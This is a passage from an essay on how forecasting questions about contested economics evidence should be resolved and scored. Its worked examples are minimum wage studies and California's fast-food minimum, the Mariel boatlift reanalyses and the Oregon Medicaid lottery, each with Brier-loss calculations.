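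The date of a summary also matters. In the repository, the median own-wage elasticity was −0.45 for the 17 studies published from 2000 to 2009 and 0.00 for the 27 published since 2020. Dube and Zipperer suggest giving more weight to recent studies because methods have improved. Neumark and Shirley, whose search ended in 2020, found no trend towards zero. The two findings don't directly contradict each other because they cover different papers and measures. Still, a scorer who counted only recent studies would need to have said so in advance.

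New studies are unlikely to change the answer to the size question soon. Dube and Zipperer list 78 published studies in the 2025 version of the repository, six more than in the first version. Only 21 of the original 72 had elasticities below −0.4. Even if all six additions did too, the total would be 27 of 78, so the median would still be above −0.4 unless the earlier entries had changed.

Both summaries could be wrong if journals are more willing to publish some results than others. Suppose minimum wages have no effect on jobs, but journals publish only estimates that are negative and statistically significant. Published estimates will then be at least about two standard errors below zero, and about 2.3 on average. That average is −0.12 for precise studies with a standard error of 0.05, and −0.47 for imprecise ones with a standard error of 0.20. Researchers can detect this *publication bias*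 by checking whether less precise studies report larger job losses. They can correct for it by plotting the estimates against their standard errors, fitting a line, and extending it to a standard error of zero, which in this example gives an effect of zero.

Hristos Doucouliagos and T. D. Stanley (2009) corrected 64 US studies for publication bias and found little or no remaining evidence of job losses. That result would change the answer to the sign question from "yes" to "no". But according to Neumark and Shirley, a 2019 meta-analysis by Paul Wolfson and Dale Belman found little effect of publication bias and a 1% fall in the employment of teenagers and other low-skilled groups for every 10% rise in the minimum wage. Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy (2019) found significant evidence that journals favour statistically significant results, but not that they favour negative ones.

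Neumark and Shirley, like Dube and Zipperer, are wary of treating more precise estimates as more accurate. A careful study may use fewer comparisons, making its estimate less precise but also less biased. If careful studies also tend to find job losses, as Neumark and Shirley suggest they might, correcting for publication bias would remove a real effect. A question that resolves to a "corrected" average should therefore specify the correction.

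### California's $20 fast-food minimum

In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage from $16 to $20 at fast-food chains with at least 60 US locations. Economists reached different answers about the effect on jobs, even though the case seemed to offer a faster test because the rise was large, the date was clear, and good employment data arrived within months.

*Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?*, a July 2025 working paper by Clemens, Edwards and Meer, reported that fast-food employment in California fell by 2.7% relative to the rest of the country between September 2023, when the state enacted the law, and September 2024. The decline was 3.2% after adjusting for earlier trends. A later revision, *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025), used two government datasets. Its median estimates after one year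 were declines of 3% in the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) and 1.5% in the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI). After two years, both datasets gave a decline of about 3.5%.

Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California’s $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, used the same two datasets and estimated that the law raised fast-food wages by about 7%. His own-wage elasticities ranged from −0.29 to +0.26 across 32 versions of the analysis. In the QCEW, the conventional comparison with other states gave −0.19, and a weighted mix of states that matched California's earlier path gave −0.04. The mix was 61% Idaho and 22% Utah, according to Altiorem's summary, *Labor market effects of California's $20 fast-food minimum wage*. Those states' economies are very different from California's, and even if their fast-food employment tracked California's before the law, nobody can check whether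 the match would have continued without it.

The table shows how two questions would resolve under each estimate. The first is the question from section 2 about a 2% job loss, asked at the date of that estimate, and the second is whether the elasticity is below −0.4. Clemens and colleagues' elasticities are approximations that use Dube's 7% wage effect.

| Estimate | Change in fast-food jobs | Own-wage elasticity | At least 2% fewer jobs? | Elasticity below −0.4? |
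|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemens and colleagues, first version | −2.7% | −0.39 | Yes | No |
| Clemens and colleagues, QCEW, one year | −3.0% | −0.43 | Yes | Yes |
| Clemens and colleagues, QWI, one year | −1.5% | −0.21 | No | No |
| Clemens and colleagues, both datasets, two years | −3.5% | −0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| Dube, QCEW, conventional comparison | −1.4% | −0.19 | No | No |
| Dube, QCEW, weighted mix of states | −0.3% | −0.04 | No | No |

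A 0.3-percentage-point change between the first version of one paper and its revision flips the answer in the last column. A threshold of −0.8 would have given "no" in every row. Because the scorer can't know in advance where the estimates will cluster, she can ask the question at several thresholds and see which ones the evidence settles.

Dube attributes part of the disagreement to how the QCEW counts workers. It includes everyone on the payroll during the pay period that contains the 12th of the month, so if a worker quits and a replacement starts within that period, both are counted. Higher pay reduced departures, which would lower the count even if the number of filled jobs stayed the same. The effect is probably modest. Altiorem's summary puts the fall in departures at three to six workers per 100 each quarter, or about 0.5 to 0.9 per two-week pay period. Even if every leaver had been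 replaced immediately, that would explain less than a third of a 3% decline. It also doesn't explain why Clemens and colleagues find the same two-year decline in the QWI, over a period that extends beyond the 2024 QWI data Dube used.

Fortune (2026) reports an April working paper from the University of California, Berkeley, which used private data such as Glassdoor job postings and DoorDash prices. It estimated that eligible workers' weekly pay rose 11% and found no fall in employment. In September, *We've Got You Covered* (Melo, Neumark and colleagues, 2026) added evidence from individual establishments. *We Just Created More Than 1,000 Synthetic Controls*, by Clemens and his co-authors, followed in October. Its title indicates how many comparison groups a researcher can build for one state. If the question resolved to "the latest working paper", the paper it referred to would have changed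 twice in six weeks.

### Five resolution dates

The last table answers two questions using the evidence available at the end of each of five years: whether US minimum wage rises reduce the employment of low-wage workers, and whether the own-wage elasticity is below −0.4. "Judgment" marks an answer that depends on which reference the scorer prefers. The other answers follow from the counts in Dube and Zipperer's repository, which includes some studies from other countries. The repository did not exist until 2024, so the entries for earlier years apply it retrospectively.

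The size question comes closest to resolving "yes" in 2010. The median for studies published from 2000 to 2009 was −0.45, but if the scorer also included studies from the 1990s, only 11 of 23 were below −0.4 and the median was just above −0.4. By 2019 the repository had 45 published studies, at most 21 of them below −0.4.

A model that gave 70% to the claim about the sign would have had a Brier loss of 0.49 against the 1995 answer. In 2010 its loss would have been 0.09 if the scorer relied on the studies from the 2000s, but 0.49 if she relied on Doucouliagos and Stanley's correction or the border-county study. A 10% credence in the claim about size would have had a loss of 0.01 in both 2019 and 2026.

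| End of | Main evidence | Do the rises reduce employment? | Is the own-wage elasticity below −0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Card and Krueger's restaurant survey | No (judgment) | No (judgment) |
| 2000 | Neumark and Wascher's payroll records; Card and Krueger's reply | Unresolved (judgment) | Unresolved: borderline on the payroll records, no on the reply (judgment) |
| 2010 | Studies from the 2000s; Doucouliagos and Stanley's correction; the border-county study | Yes on the studies from the 2000s, no on the other two (judgment) | Yes on the studies from the 2000s, no if the 1990s count too (judgment) |
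| 2019 | Cengiz and colleagues; Wolfson and Belman's meta-analysis | No on the first, yes on the second (judgment) | No |
| 2026 | Both summaries of the literature; Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez; Dube's comparison of states | Yes if most published estimates decide it, unresolved if the rival teams must agree (judgment) | No |

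## Reanalyses of the Mariel boatlift that do not converge

A scorer with an unresolved question about minimum wages can wait for more data, because every rise gives economists some. Waiting helps much less when the question is about a single past event, such as the Mariel boatlift, which brought about 125,000 Cubans to Florida in 1980. Economists have studied the boatlift for more than 35 years, mostly with one household survey, and still disagree about whether it lowered wages in Miami.

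Fidel Castro announced on 20 April 1980 that Cubans could leave for the US from the port of Mariel, and more than 100,000 had arrived by 3 June. Most settled in Miami, and about 60% had not finished high school. Borjas (2017), in *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos*, estimates that the arrivals increased Miami's labour force by 8.4% and its number of workers without a high school diploma ("dropouts") by 18.4%.

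Immigrants usually move to places where wages are high, so a simple comparison of cities can show high immigration alongside high wages even if immigration lowers wages. The Mariel Cubans went to Miami because Castro had opened a port and earlier Cuban immigrants lived in the city, so the event looked like a clean test of immigration's effect on wages. But *Labour by Design* (2022), a review of work by David Card and two other economists, points out that Miami is only one city and that a recession followed in 1982. Borjas adds that riots killed 18 people in Miami within a month of the boatlift's start, and that the drug trade was changing the city's economy.

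### Four studies of one survey

The four main studies use the Current Population Survey (CPS), a US government survey of households. Its March edition covers earnings over the previous year. Another CPS file, the outgoing rotation groups (ORG), covers current pay and includes about twice as many high school dropouts in Miami each year.

Card's *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market* (1990) compared Miami with Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Tampa–St. Petersburg and found virtually no effect on the wages or unemployment of less-skilled workers. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) works through one of Card's comparisons, in which unemployment rose 1.1 percentage points less in Miami than in the other cities. The standard error was 1.5, so the data couldn't rule out a rise of almost two points relative to those cities.

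Borjas argued that Card should have looked separately at high school dropouts, the workers most likely to compete with the new arrivals. He also objected to the comparison cities, which Card chose partly because their economies grew about as fast as Miami's through 1984. If the boatlift hurt Miami, that rule would select cities that were doing badly for other reasons and hide the harm. Between 1977 and 1980, employment grew 15.3% in Miami and 6.9% in Card's four cities. Using other comparison cities, Borjas found that dropouts' wages in Miami fell by 10% to 30% and recovered by 1990.

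Peri and Yasenov (2019), in *The Labor Market Effects of a Refugee Wave*, used a broader group of dropouts and found no significant difference between Miami and a weighted mix of other cities. Clemens and Hunt (2019), in *The Labor Market Effects of Refugee Waves*, attributed the conflicting results to the survey. The racial make-up of its small Miami samples changed around the time of the boatlift for unrelated reasons, and Clemens and Hunt argue that this change can explain the measured fall in wages.

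Recent work has added little on wages. Moev (2025), in *Correlated Synthetic Controls*, used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a different survey that follows the same households over time. He found some fall in low-skilled wages, but his sample had only 25 low-skilled men and covered all of Florida, because the public data don't identify cities. He warns against generalizing from this sample. Other papers since 2020 have studied the boatlift's effects on crime and local budgets.

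| Study | Data | Workers studied | Comparison | Result for wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | CPS | Non-Cubans, including less-skilled groups, and earlier Cuban immigrants | Four cities | Virtually no effect |
| Borjas | CPS, March and ORG | Non-Hispanic male dropouts aged 25–59 | Several sets of cities | Fall of 10% to 30% |
| Peri and Yasenov | CPS, mainly ORG | Non-Cuban dropouts aged 19–65, both sexes | Weighted mix of cities | No significant difference |
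| Clemens and Hunt | CPS | Small subgroups used in earlier studies | Racial make-up before and after the boatlift | Change in make-up can explain the conflict |
| Moev | Panel Study of Income Dynamics | Male household heads in Florida without a college degree | Weighted mixes of workers in other states | Some fall, in a very small sample |

### What synthetic control can settle

The weighted mix of cities is built with a method called *synthetic control*. The researcher picks characteristics that matter for wages, such as past wages and the share of low-skilled workers, then uses a computer to find the mix of other cities that best matched Miami on those characteristics before 1980. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. If the mix closely tracked Miami before the boatlift, its later wages estimate what Miami's would have been had the boatlift not happened.

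More than one mix of cities may match Miami's pay before the event. In an example adapted from Moev, average weekly pay in Miami is $420 and then $480 in the two years before an event. It is $400 and $450 in city A, $440 and $510 in city B, and $500 and $600 in city C. A mix of half A and half B matches Miami exactly in both years, and so does a mix of 80% A and 20% C. Suppose that after the event pay is $470 in A, $540 in B and $560 in C. The first mix predicts $505 for Miami and the second predicts $488. If pay in Miami is actually $495, the event is estimated to have lowered it by $10 using the first mix, but raised it by $7 using the second.

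Researchers reduce this ambiguity by matching on more years and characteristics. Even so, the first version of Peri and Yasenov's study had more than 40 cities to choose from but only seven periods before the boatlift, as Doudchenko and Imbens (2016) note in *Balancing, Regression, Difference-In-Differences and Synthetic Control Methods*.

Borjas shows that the mix of comparison cities depends heavily on the characteristics chosen for matching. When he matched on growth in employment, in dropouts' employment and in dropouts' wages, Anaheim and Rochester received the largest weights. When he matched on employment growth and the shares of Hispanic and Black workers, the mix was almost entirely Los Angeles and Greensboro. Replacing the Hispanic share with the Cuban share changed the mix to Newark, Greensboro and Tampa.

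The estimated effect on wages depended more on the survey than on which cities were compared with Miami. Across five sets of characteristics used to choose those cities, the March survey gave effects between −0.30 and −0.37 log points (falls of about 26% to 31%), and the ORG gave effects between −0.07 and −0.16 (about 7% to 15%). Synthetic control can improve the comparison with Miami, but it can't correct a poor measurement of wages in Miami itself.

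### How few workers, and which ones

Borjas's March sample averages 19.5 Miami men a year before 1990. His main short-run comparison uses earnings from 1977–1979, for which the survey has 65 men, and 1981–1986, for which it has 112. If the standard deviation of these men's log wages is 0.5, the change in their average has a standard error of about 0.08 and a 95% margin of error of about 0.16 either way. This is consistent with the 2017 version of Peri and Yasenov's paper, in which they argue that errors in the March data alone could produce differences of 15% or even 20%.

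Borjas also compared Miami with all 123,410 possible groups of four cities. The average effect was −0.283 in the March survey and −0.087 in the ORG, and almost all the March estimates were statistically significant. This is a good answer to the charge that he picked convenient comparison cities. But every comparison used the same Miami men, so if the survey happened to reach unusually low-paid men after 1980, all 123,410 estimates would share the error.

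Peri and Yasenov enlarged the sample by including women and non-Cuban Hispanics, and Borjas objects to both additions. Women were entering the workforce faster in some cities than in others, which changes average wages even if nobody's pay changes. About half of the non-Cuban Hispanics who would be added were immigrants who arrived during the 1980s, typically on very low pay. Including them would lower the average wage in comparison cities such as Los Angeles and hide a fall in Miami. When Borjas added women and adjusted for sex, the estimated effect shrank but stayed negative.

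The estimated effect on unemployment also depends on which workers are counted. *Modeling Migration-Induced Unemployment* (2023) cites Card's finding that Cuban unemployment in Miami rose sharply, and calculates that 15 local Cubans lost work for every 100 who joined the Cuban labour force. But Card's 1989 working paper reports no substantial effect on earlier Cuban immigrants, so the rise may have been mostly among the new arrivals, whom a question about existing workers would exclude.

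### The racial make-up of the sample

In the March survey, the Black share of Miami's male dropouts jumped from 36.3% in 1978 to 63.0% in 1979. Suppose white dropouts earned $10 an hour and Black dropouts $7. Even if no one's pay changed, the jump would lower the average wage by 9%, from $8.91 to $8.11.

Borjas (2017), in *Still More on Mariel*, accepts that the jump is almost certainly a flaw in the data, but replies that it came too early to explain the fall. Wages fell most between 1979 and 1983, when the Black share in the sample hardly changed. He also drops the years before 1979, leaving 1979 and 1980 as the baseline. The estimated effect for 1984–1986, relative to all other cities, is then −0.385, almost the same as the original −0.393. This is his best answer to Clemens and Hunt, although the new baseline contains only 35 Miami men.

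Adjusting for race with the original baseline shrank that estimate from −0.393 to −0.251. Across the 123,410 comparisons, the median race-adjusted effect was −0.18 in the March survey and −0.05 in the ORG. The changing sample therefore seems to explain part of the measured fall, but not all of it under Borjas's adjustment.

Borjas's adjustment assumes the same racial wage gap in every city in a given year. If the Black men who entered Miami's sample were paid unusually little even compared with Black dropouts elsewhere, the adjustment is too small. Clemens responded that allowing the gap to vary by city and education removes much of the fall in wages. Borjas tested such a model and found effects close to zero in the March survey, but he argued that it removes part of the effect he wants to measure. In his example, immigration cuts white workers' pay from $10 to $9 and Black workers' pay from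 $7 to $4. If half the workers are Black, average pay falls by 23.5%, but the estimated fall is only 10% if the wider racial gap is attributed to something other than immigration.

The version Borjas tested would give a near-zero result whatever happened to wages, which is a more basic problem. For each year, it fits a separate average wage to every combination of city, education, age and race, subtracts that average, and treats the remainder as the adjusted wage. The remainders in each group average about zero by construction, so the result isn't evidence for either side.

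### The best case for each side

Borjas can point out that Miami's male dropouts had the largest fall in wages of any of the 44 cities in the March survey, while the fall for men with only a high school diploma was unremarkable. When he compared each city with its own synthetic control, Miami again had the most negative result, in both the March survey and the ORG. If the boatlift had no effect and all the cities' estimates were equally noisy, Miami would have the most negative result only one time in 44. The true chance is probably higher, because cities with small samples have extreme results more often.

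The timing helps the case for no effect. The estimated fall in wages was largest in 1984–1986, but Peri and Yasenov find that by 1985 the Cuban share of Miami's dropouts had returned to about its level before the boatlift. Borjas concedes that a delayed effect is hard to reconcile with standard theory, which predicts the largest fall immediately, but suggests that employers may have taken years to lower real wages. Employers also seem to have chosen methods that needed more low-skilled workers, which could have kept wages from falling. Lewis (2004), in *How Did the Miami Labor Market Absorb the Mariel Immigrants*, found that after the boatlift fewer people used computers at work in Miami than in cities that had started with similar levels of computer-based employment.

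Neither case settles the question. The larger samples and Clemens and Hunt's criticism make a 30% fall doubtful, but the data aren't precise enough to distinguish a fall of 5% or 10% from none.

### Three ways to resolve the question

Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to the claim that the boatlift lowered the wages of Miami's non-Cuban high school dropouts. A scorer could resolve the claim using the latest paper or an average of the papers, or leave it unresolved. For simplicity, a paper counts as "no" if it finds no significant fall or attributes the fall to the sample.

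Under the first rule, the answer depends on the month. Borjas released his working paper in September 2015 (yes). Peri and Yasenov answered in December (no), and Borjas replied in January 2016 (yes). Clemens and Hunt's working paper followed in May 2017 (no), and Borjas replied again in June (yes). The journal versions of the two opposing papers appeared in 2019 (no), and Moev's 2025 paper would change the answer again if results for Florida count. Each change moves the model's Brier loss between 0.09 and 0.49, so whether the model scores better or worse than a constant 50% forecast depends on which paper came out last.

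The result of averaging depends on what the scorer averages, even if averaging seems fairer. Only one of the four main studies supports "yes", so a majority vote gives "no". Averaging the estimates, with Card's and Peri and Yasenov's counted as zero and Borjas's as a 20% fall, gives a mean fall of about 7%, so the answer is "yes". Counting Borjas's two replies as separate papers would make the vote a 3–3 tie, although they add no new workers to the data.

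| Rule | Answer | Brier loss for a credence of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest paper, end of 2015 | No | 0.49 |
| Latest paper, end of June 2017 | Yes | 0.09 |
| Latest paper, end of 2019 | No | 0.49 |
| Majority of the four main studies | No | 0.49 |
| Mean of three estimates | Yes | 0.09 |
| Leave unresolved | None | None |

Averaging works well when papers make independent errors. If n papers have equally noisy estimates and the correlation between any two papers' errors is ρ, together they are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent papers. Four papers with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1. Reanalyses can still expose a mistake, as Clemens and Hunt did with the racial make-up of the sample, but they can't supply the workers whom the survey never reached. (Experiments that give one dataset to many teams also produce conflicting answers.)

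Leaving the question unresolved is the best of the three rules for Mariel, because the other two give precise scores that depend on arbitrary choices. But it leaves the model's credence untested. A scorer could also misuse the rule by dropping questions on which a favoured model did badly, so she should set the condition for resolution before seeing any credences. For example, the question could count as resolved only if the rival teams' preferred estimates are on the same side of a stated threshold. A threshold helped with minimum wages, but the Mariel estimates run from about zero to a 30% fall, so any threshold within that range divides them.

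### Evidence from outside Miami

Better evidence on whether immigration in general lowers the wages of competing workers has to come from other places and other waves of immigration. Economists often express this effect as the percentage change in wages when the number of workers rises by 1%. Borjas's Miami estimates imply a figure between −0.5 and −1.5. His 2003 study of skill groups across the US gave −0.3 to −0.4, so 10% more workers in a group would lower its wages by 3% to 4%. He also cites Joan Monras's estimate of −0.7, based on migration after Mexico's peso crisis, and Joan Llull's of about −1.2, based on migration caused by events such as wars and natural disasters.

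Many other studies, which compare US cities, find little or no effect. Borjas attributes this to immigrants choosing high-wage cities and to existing workers and firms moving in response to their arrival. Peri and Yasenov instead suggest that employers adapt and that immigrants and existing workers often do different jobs, so one group can raise demand for the other.

Clemens and Hunt re-examined other refugee waves, including the arrival of post-Soviet refugees in Israel. Some studies of these waves had found large falls in wages. Because immigrants tend to choose prosperous places, researchers had used an *instrument*, a variable that predicts where immigrants go but should not otherwise affect wages. They had divided both the instrument and the number of immigrants by the same figure, so both ratios were large wherever that figure was small, even if the instrument and the number of immigrants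 were unrelated. Clemens and Hunt conclude that the effect on the average native-born worker is small, and that the evidence doesn't support claims of large harm to dropouts.

That is consistent with modest harm to dropouts, so a claim that immigration lowers their wages at all is much harder to resolve than a claim that it greatly lowers the average native worker's wage. For either claim, a scorer could choose a set of migration events in advance and take one estimate from each, so that Miami counts only once however many more papers economists write about it.

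## What the Oregon health insurance lottery settled

Much of the Mariel dispute is about which cities and workers to compare. A lottery removes that problem, and in 2008 Oregon held one for places in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Economists who followed the entrants could answer some questions about insurance within two years. Others stayed open because detecting a small or rare effect takes a lot of people, even when the comparison is fair.

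### Winning a place and having insurance

Almost 90,000 people joined a waiting list for the limited places, and the state drew about 30,000 names. Winners could apply for themselves and their households, but they got insurance only if they completed the application and qualified. Among other conditions, they needed an income below the federal poverty level and less than $2,000 in assets.

For *The Oregon Experiment* (2013), Baicker, Taubman and colleagues interviewed 12,229 lottery winners and losers around Portland, on average 25 months after the lottery began. Winning had raised the chance of having Medicaid by only 24.1 percentage points. The researchers compared all winners with all losers, rather than only the insured winners, because people who complete an application may be sicker or better organized than those who don't. They then scaled up the difference to estimate the effect of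 having Medicaid.

About 30% of lottery losers screened positive for depression, and winning lowered that share by about 2.2 points. If winning affected depression only by getting people insured, the whole drop came from the 24.1% whose coverage depended on the draw. Dividing 2.2 by 0.241 gives a drop of about 9 points for those people. The division also widens the margin of error about fourfold.

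A question about the lottery has to specify whether it concerns the effect of winning or the effect of Medicaid itself. "Did winning lower depression by at least 5 points?" resolves no, because the interval for the effect of winning runs from a fall of about 4 points to a fall of 0.4. "Did Medicaid lower depression by at least 5 points?" resolves yes on the point estimate.

### The results after two years

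The table gives the effects of having Medicaid. The 95% interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Outcome | Average among losers | Change with Medicaid | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's office visits in the past year | 5.5 | +2.7 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| Prescription drugs currently taken | 1.8 | +0.7 | 0.2 to 1.1 |
| Any medical debt | 56.8% | −13.3 points | −21.6 to −5.0 |
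| Out-of-pocket medical costs above 30% of income | 5.5% | −4.5 points | −8.3 to −0.7 |
| Positive screening for depression | 30.0% | −9.2 points | −16.7 to −1.6 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | 119.3 | −0.5 | −3.0 to 1.9 |
| High total cholesterol | 14.1% | −2.4 points | −7.8 to 2.9 |
| Glycated haemoglobin (blood sugar) | 5.3% | +0.01 points | −0.09 to 0.11 |

People with Medicaid used more care, had less medical debt and were less likely to screen positive for depression. The confidence intervals for Medicaid's effects on the three physical measures all include zero.

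In the interviews, Medicaid appeared to add 0.09 emergency visits a year, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.42, so a scorer might have concluded that it made no difference. Taubman, Allen and colleagues (2014), in *Medicaid Increases Emergency-Department Use*, then checked hospital records and found an increase of 0.41 visits per person over about 18 months, or 40%. That is about 0.27 a year, within the interval from the interviews. The interviews had been too imprecise to detect the increase, and people may also have misremembered their visits. Taubman and colleagues also report an increase in hospital stays that appeared in the records but not in the survey answers.

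### What the physical-health results excluded

The headline of Harvard School of Public Health's *Expanding Medicaid lowers rates of depression, reduces financial strain* continued "but no improvement shown in physical health". The wording is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean "Medicaid does not improve physical health", a much stronger claim. An effect that is not statistically significant may be zero, or it may be real but too small for the study to detect.

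Glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, illustrates which effects the study could have detected. A level of 6.5% or more is a sign of diabetes. Medicaid raised the share of people taking diabetes drugs by 5.4 percentage points. Clinical trials suggest that these drugs lower levels by about 1 percentage point in the people who take them. Baicker and colleagues calculate that the expected fall, averaged over everyone, is about 0.05 percentage points.

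The interval runs from a fall of 0.09 to a rise of 0.11. It excludes a fall of 0.1, about twice what the drug trials predict, but includes the predicted fall of 0.05, no change, and a rise of 0.1. If the true fall were 0.05, a study this precise would produce a statistically significant result less than one time in five, so the absence of one is unsurprising.

The result is still weak evidence against the predicted fall. An estimate of +0.01 is about twice as likely if the true effect is zero as if it is −0.05. Someone who thought the two effects equally likely beforehand should now put the probability of a zero effect at about two-thirds.

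The study ruled out more of the possible effects on heart disease. The researchers combined blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and other factors into a predicted ten-year risk of a heart attack or similar event. They could reject a fall of more than 20% in that risk, or of more than 10% among people who already had a relevant diagnosis such as diabetes. Anyone who expected Medicaid to greatly improve heart health within two years was wrong, at least on these measures.

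A 2024 reanalysis using machine learning found health improvements that the original analysis had not, according to The Bulwark's *One Big Deadly Bill*. Baicker and colleagues had published nearly all their planned analyses in advance, which limited their freedom to search for a favourable result. Anyone writing a question that resolves to "the Oregon data" should therefore specify whether later reanalyses count.

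### Why Oregon could not settle whether Medicaid saves lives

Blase and Cannon, two critics of government health programmes, argued in *How Do We Know if ACA Expansion Worked?* (2025) that randomized trials like Oregon's deserve more trust than studies without random assignment. Angela Wyse and Bruce Meyer, whose study had found that Medicaid saved lives, replied in a letter printed in The Bulwark that only about 70 of Oregon's 9,000 new enrollees died.

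Wyse and Meyer say the Oregon estimate is consistent with both no effect on deaths and a reduction several times larger than theirs, and a rough calculation supports them. If 70 of the 9,000 winners who gained Medicaid would have died without it, and Medicaid prevents 21% of deaths, as Wyse and Meyer estimate, it would have saved about 15 people. At the same death rate, there would be about 230 deaths among all 30,000 winners, and chance alone would typically move that total by about 15. Chance variation among the losers would make the effect even harder to detect.

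A larger experiment followed by accident. The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, sent letters about insurance options to 3.9 million randomly chosen households that had paid a tax penalty for being uninsured. In *Health Insurance and Mortality*, Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin compared them with similar households that got no letter. Coverage rose, and deaths among middle-aged adults fell over the next two years. A news report quoted in *The accidental experiment that saved 700 lives* (2022), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, gives one fewer death for every 1,648 people aged 45 to 64 who received a letter.

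The letters raised coverage by only about 1.2 percentage points, so the 1,648 letters sent per life saved would have insured roughly 20 extra people. One life saved for every 20 people insured is implausible when only about one in 130 of Oregon's enrollees died. Wyse and Meyer convert the published estimate into an impossible 122% reduction in deaths, with a lower bound of 28%. The experiment is good evidence that the letters saved some lives, but it provides little information about how many lives a year of insurance saves.

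*Medicaid and Mortality* (Miller, Johnson and Wherry, 2019) used a natural experiment instead. The Affordable Care Act (ACA) of 2010 allowed states to open Medicaid to adults with incomes up to 138% of the poverty level, but some refused. The researchers linked survey answers to death records and compared low-income adults aged 55 to 64 in the two groups of states. According to the Mercatus Center's *If Medicaid Expansion Saves Lives, We Still Don't Know How*, death rates in the two groups had moved in parallel before the expansions, then fell in the states that expanded.

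Kaestner (2021), in *Mortality and Science*, argued that neither study provides much useful information. Both had too little statistical power to detect an effect of reasonable size, so any significant estimate was likely to be grossly exaggerated, for the same reason that imprecise minimum-wage studies exaggerate effects when journals publish only significant results. He added that the comparison of states was probably biased and that the letter experiment's results don't apply to other people. Both teams published replies. His point about exaggeration is convincing, given the 122%, but an exaggerated effect can still have the right sign.

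### Saved by Medicaid

Wyse and Meyer (2023), in *Saved by Medicaid*, addressed the lack of statistical power by using records of 37 million low-income adults, almost the whole population the ACA expansions were meant to reach. They linked the 2010 census to tax, Medicaid and death records, and compared states that expanded Medicaid at different times or not at all. Expansion raised enrolment by 12 percentage points and lowered the annual risk of death across all these adults by 2.5% (interval 0.4% to 4.4%). Dividing that reduction by the rise in enrolment, as in Oregon, gives a 21% lower risk for the people who enrolled (interval about 4% to 38%). They estimate that the expansions saved about 27,400 lives by 2022. The study gained wide attention in May 2025, when the National Bureau of Economic Research issued a new version as Congress debated Medicaid cuts.

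Blase and Cannon worry that researchers without a randomized design can pick the results they like. Wyse and Meyer limited that freedom by registering their analysis plan in advance, which economists rarely do for such studies. They also checked whether expansion states were simply getting healthier. When they subtracted the trend among richer adults, whose coverage barely changed, the estimated effect on enrollees was still 17.7%.

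When Wyse and Meyer added disabled people, most of whom already qualified for Medicaid, the estimated reduction in mortality shrank from 2.5% to 1.3% and was no longer significant at the 5% level. They also had no data on causes of death, so they couldn't show how insurance prevented deaths. The missing data matters because the Oregon study found little change in heart risk, although its enrollees had been covered for an average of only 17 months.

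Other researchers can get a different sign from similar comparisons. In the tutorial *Difference-in-Differences for Regional Data*, Mendez finds that expansion adds 0.12 deaths per 100,000 people if every area counts equally, and prevents 2.56 if areas are weighted by population. The first estimand is the effect in the average area and the second is the effect on the average person, so a question about lives saved should use the second.

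Commentators confused two other estimands when Congress debated the cuts. The economist Natasha Sarin estimated that the bill and the expiry of insurance subsidies would together cause over 100,000 deaths, and probably closer to 200,000. Reason's *Debunking the 100,000 Medicaid Deaths Myth* (2025) replied that Wyse and Meyer's interval of 0.4% to 4.5% implies between 3,000 and 37,000 deaths over ten years if 16 million people lose insurance.

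Those figures imply that about 820,000 of the 16 million people, or 5%, would die anyway. Reason therefore seems to have applied the effect on all low-income adults, most of whose coverage never changed, to a group in which everyone loses coverage. The effect on enrollees fits that group better and gives about 170,000 deaths, with a range from 30,000 to 310,000. Even this range is too narrow, because some of the 16 million would lose private insurance instead of Medicaid, and losing insurance may not have exactly the opposite effect of gaining it.

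### Five credences from 2008

Suppose that when the lottery began, an economist had stated five credences about how having Medicaid would affect Oregon's entrants over two years. A claim resolves yes if the whole 95% interval is on the side of zero she predicted, and no if it is all on the other side. The claim is partly resolved if the interval includes zero but excludes effects large enough to interest her.

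| Claim | Her credence | Status | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to doctors rise | 90% | Resolved: yes | 0.01 |
| Fewer people have medical debt | 80% | Resolved: yes | 0.04 |
| Fewer people screen positive for depression | 60% | Resolved: yes | 0.16 |
| Average systolic blood pressure falls | 70% | Partly resolved: a fall of 3 mm Hg or more is excluded | None |
| Fewer people die | 60% | Open | None |

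Her average loss on the three resolved claims is 0.07. Counting the two results that were not significant as "no" would have added losses of 0.49 and 0.36 and raised her average to 0.21. A sceptic who agreed with her on the first three claims but gave 20% to the last two would have averaged 0.06. That scoring would have ranked the sceptic far ahead, even though the Oregon study had hardly tested the claim about deaths.

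Dropping the unresolved claims has the opposite bias because, like some void rules, it favours forecasters who expect large effects. Someone who expects Medicaid to improve everything collects three correct answers and risks little on the rest. (The depression result is also less secure than the other two, because its interval comes close to zero, and a later section shows how to allow for that in the score.)

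Asking whether blood pressure fell by at least a certain amount recovers some information. Suppose the economist had also given 25% to a fall of at least 3 mm Hg. The lowest value in the interval is −2.97, so that claim resolves no and she loses 0.06. Her original 70% credence in any fall was then made up of 25% for a large fall and 45% for a smaller one. If she rules out the large fall and leaves the other possibilities in proportion, her credence in any fall drops to 45/75, or 60%. This is only approximate because it treats the end of the interval as a hard limit, but it shows how a claim can be partly resolved while its answer remains unknown.

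The claim about deaths would be more likely to resolve yes if she had made it about low-income adults across the US. Wyse and Meyer's interval excludes zero, so under the same rule the claim would resolve yes and she would receive a penalty of 0.16. A cautious scorer might wait for another team to confirm the result, because the interval's lower end is close to zero and the study had no lottery to guarantee a fair comparison.

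### From Oregon to other states and years

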